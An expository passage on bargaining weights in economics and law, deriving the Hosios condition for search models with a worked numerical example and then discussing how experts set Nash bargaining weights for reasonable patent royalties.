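(∂m/∂v) × s = k.

Both conditions hold together if

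1 − α = (v/m) × ∂m/∂v.

The right-hand side is the percentage by which hires rise when vacancies rise by 1 per cent. If doubling both unemployed workers and vacancies doubles hires, the percentages for vacancies and unemployed workers add up to 1, so the worker's weight must equal the percentage by which hires rise when unemployment rises by 1 per cent. This is the Hosios condition, which the economist Arthur Hosios published in 1990.

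For example, suppose there are 100 unemployed workers and v vacancies, and the number of hires is half the square root of 100v. A 1 per cent rise in either workers or vacancies then raises hires by about half a per cent, so the efficient weight is 0.5. Each hire creates a surplus of $40,000, and each vacancy costs $10,000.

| Worker's weight | Vacancies | Hires | Gain to each hired worker | Total surplus after vacancy costs |
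|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 196 | 70 | $12,000 | $840,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 30 | $28,000 | $840,000 |

Because firms only break even, workers receive the entire net surplus. An unemployed worker receives $10,000 on average with a weight of 0.5 but only $8,400 with a weight of 0.7, even though the higher weight raises the wage of anyone who is hired. With a weight of 0.3 there are more jobs, but firms spend too much competing to fill them. A government could also correct the outcome without changing the weight. If the weight is 0.7, a subsidy of $4,000 per vacancy, funded by a flat tax on the workers, would bring the number of vacancies back to 100.

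Economists calibrating a search model often set the worker's weight to satisfy the Hosios condition, which makes the model's baseline economy efficient. This weight is a convenient benchmark, but it is not an estimate of workers' bargaining power. Actual weights depend on things like patience and the right to make proposals, which have no obvious connection with how vacancies turn into hires, so there is no reason to expect these weights to satisfy the condition.

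### Patent royalties

In the United States, a court may order an infringer to pay the patent holder a reasonable royalty. The 1970 judgment in *Georgia-Pacific v. United States Plywood* lists fifteen factors for setting it. The last is the royalty that a willing patent holder and licensee would have agreed on in reasonable negotiations when the infringement began. That royalty must also leave the licensee a reasonable profit, a condition close to strict individual rationality.

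Experts have applied bargaining models to this imaginary negotiation, typically starting from an equal split of the surplus. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit objected to that starting point in *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014). According to Kryskowski and Kryskowski, judges have criticised Nash-based royalties because experts often failed to apply the model to the facts of the case, and because the model is hard to explain to a jury.

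Kryskowski and Kryskowski propose to build the weight from the facts. Each side gives its own strength and the other side's strength a score between 0 and 1. If the patent holder's two scores are P and P′ and the licensee's are Q and Q′, the patent holder's weight is

α = 1/2 + (P + P′ − Q − Q′)/4.

The scores can reflect factors such as how many firms want a licence, how much market share the patent would bring, or how long it has left to run. Suppose there are four possible licensees and one patent holder, which gives a score of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and the patent would bring the patent holder half of the market share it wants, which gives 0.5. The patent holder averages these to score its own strength at 0.625. The licensee considers only the patent's age and, with 15 of 20 years left, scores the patent holder at 0.75. If the two sides score the licensee's strength at 1/2 and 2/3, the patent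 holder's weight is about 0.55.

They also consider weights that depend only on the two fallbacks. The table shows each method applied to their patented product, which earns 25 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. The patent holder's fallback is 0.1 of the profit and the manufacturer's is 0.3.

| How the expert sets the weight | Patent holder's weight | Royalty, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
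| Equal weights | 0.50 | 10.0% |
| Scores for perceived strength | 0.55 | 10.8% |
| One half plus half the difference between the fallbacks | 0.40 | 8.5% |
| Patent holder's share of the two fallbacks added together | 0.25 | 6.25% |

The last two methods count the patent holder's weak fallback twice, once in the disagreement payoff and again in the weight. Kryskowski and Kryskowski relate the last method to Rubinstein's game by assuming that a party with a better fallback is more patient. But a small inventor with no other licensee may be in no hurry, and a large manufacturer with an alternative technology may be losing sales every month. The scores are not tied directly to the fallbacks, but the number of possible licensees also affects what the patent holder could earn elsewhere, so the same advantage can still be counted twice. Kryskowski and Kryskowski concede that assigning the scores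 can be "somewhat arbitrary".

An expert could instead estimate the weight from licences that the patent holder has already granted. The expert would need to know the profits and fallbacks behind each licence, as in the stent study, and to assume that the patent holder would have bargained as well against the infringer as against other firms. Grennan's results suggest that this assumption is often wrong.

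The fallbacks are uncertain too. Kryskowski and Kryskowski (2024), in *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II*, replace each with a range of equally likely values and derive a single royalty from the resulting distribution. If the patent holder's fallback is between 0 and 0.2 of the profit and the manufacturer's is between 0.2 and 0.4, equal weights give royalties from 7.5 to 12.5 per cent, with an average of 10 per cent. With the fallbacks fixed at 0.1 and 0.3, the patent holder's weight would have to range from 1/3 to 2/3 to produce the same spread.
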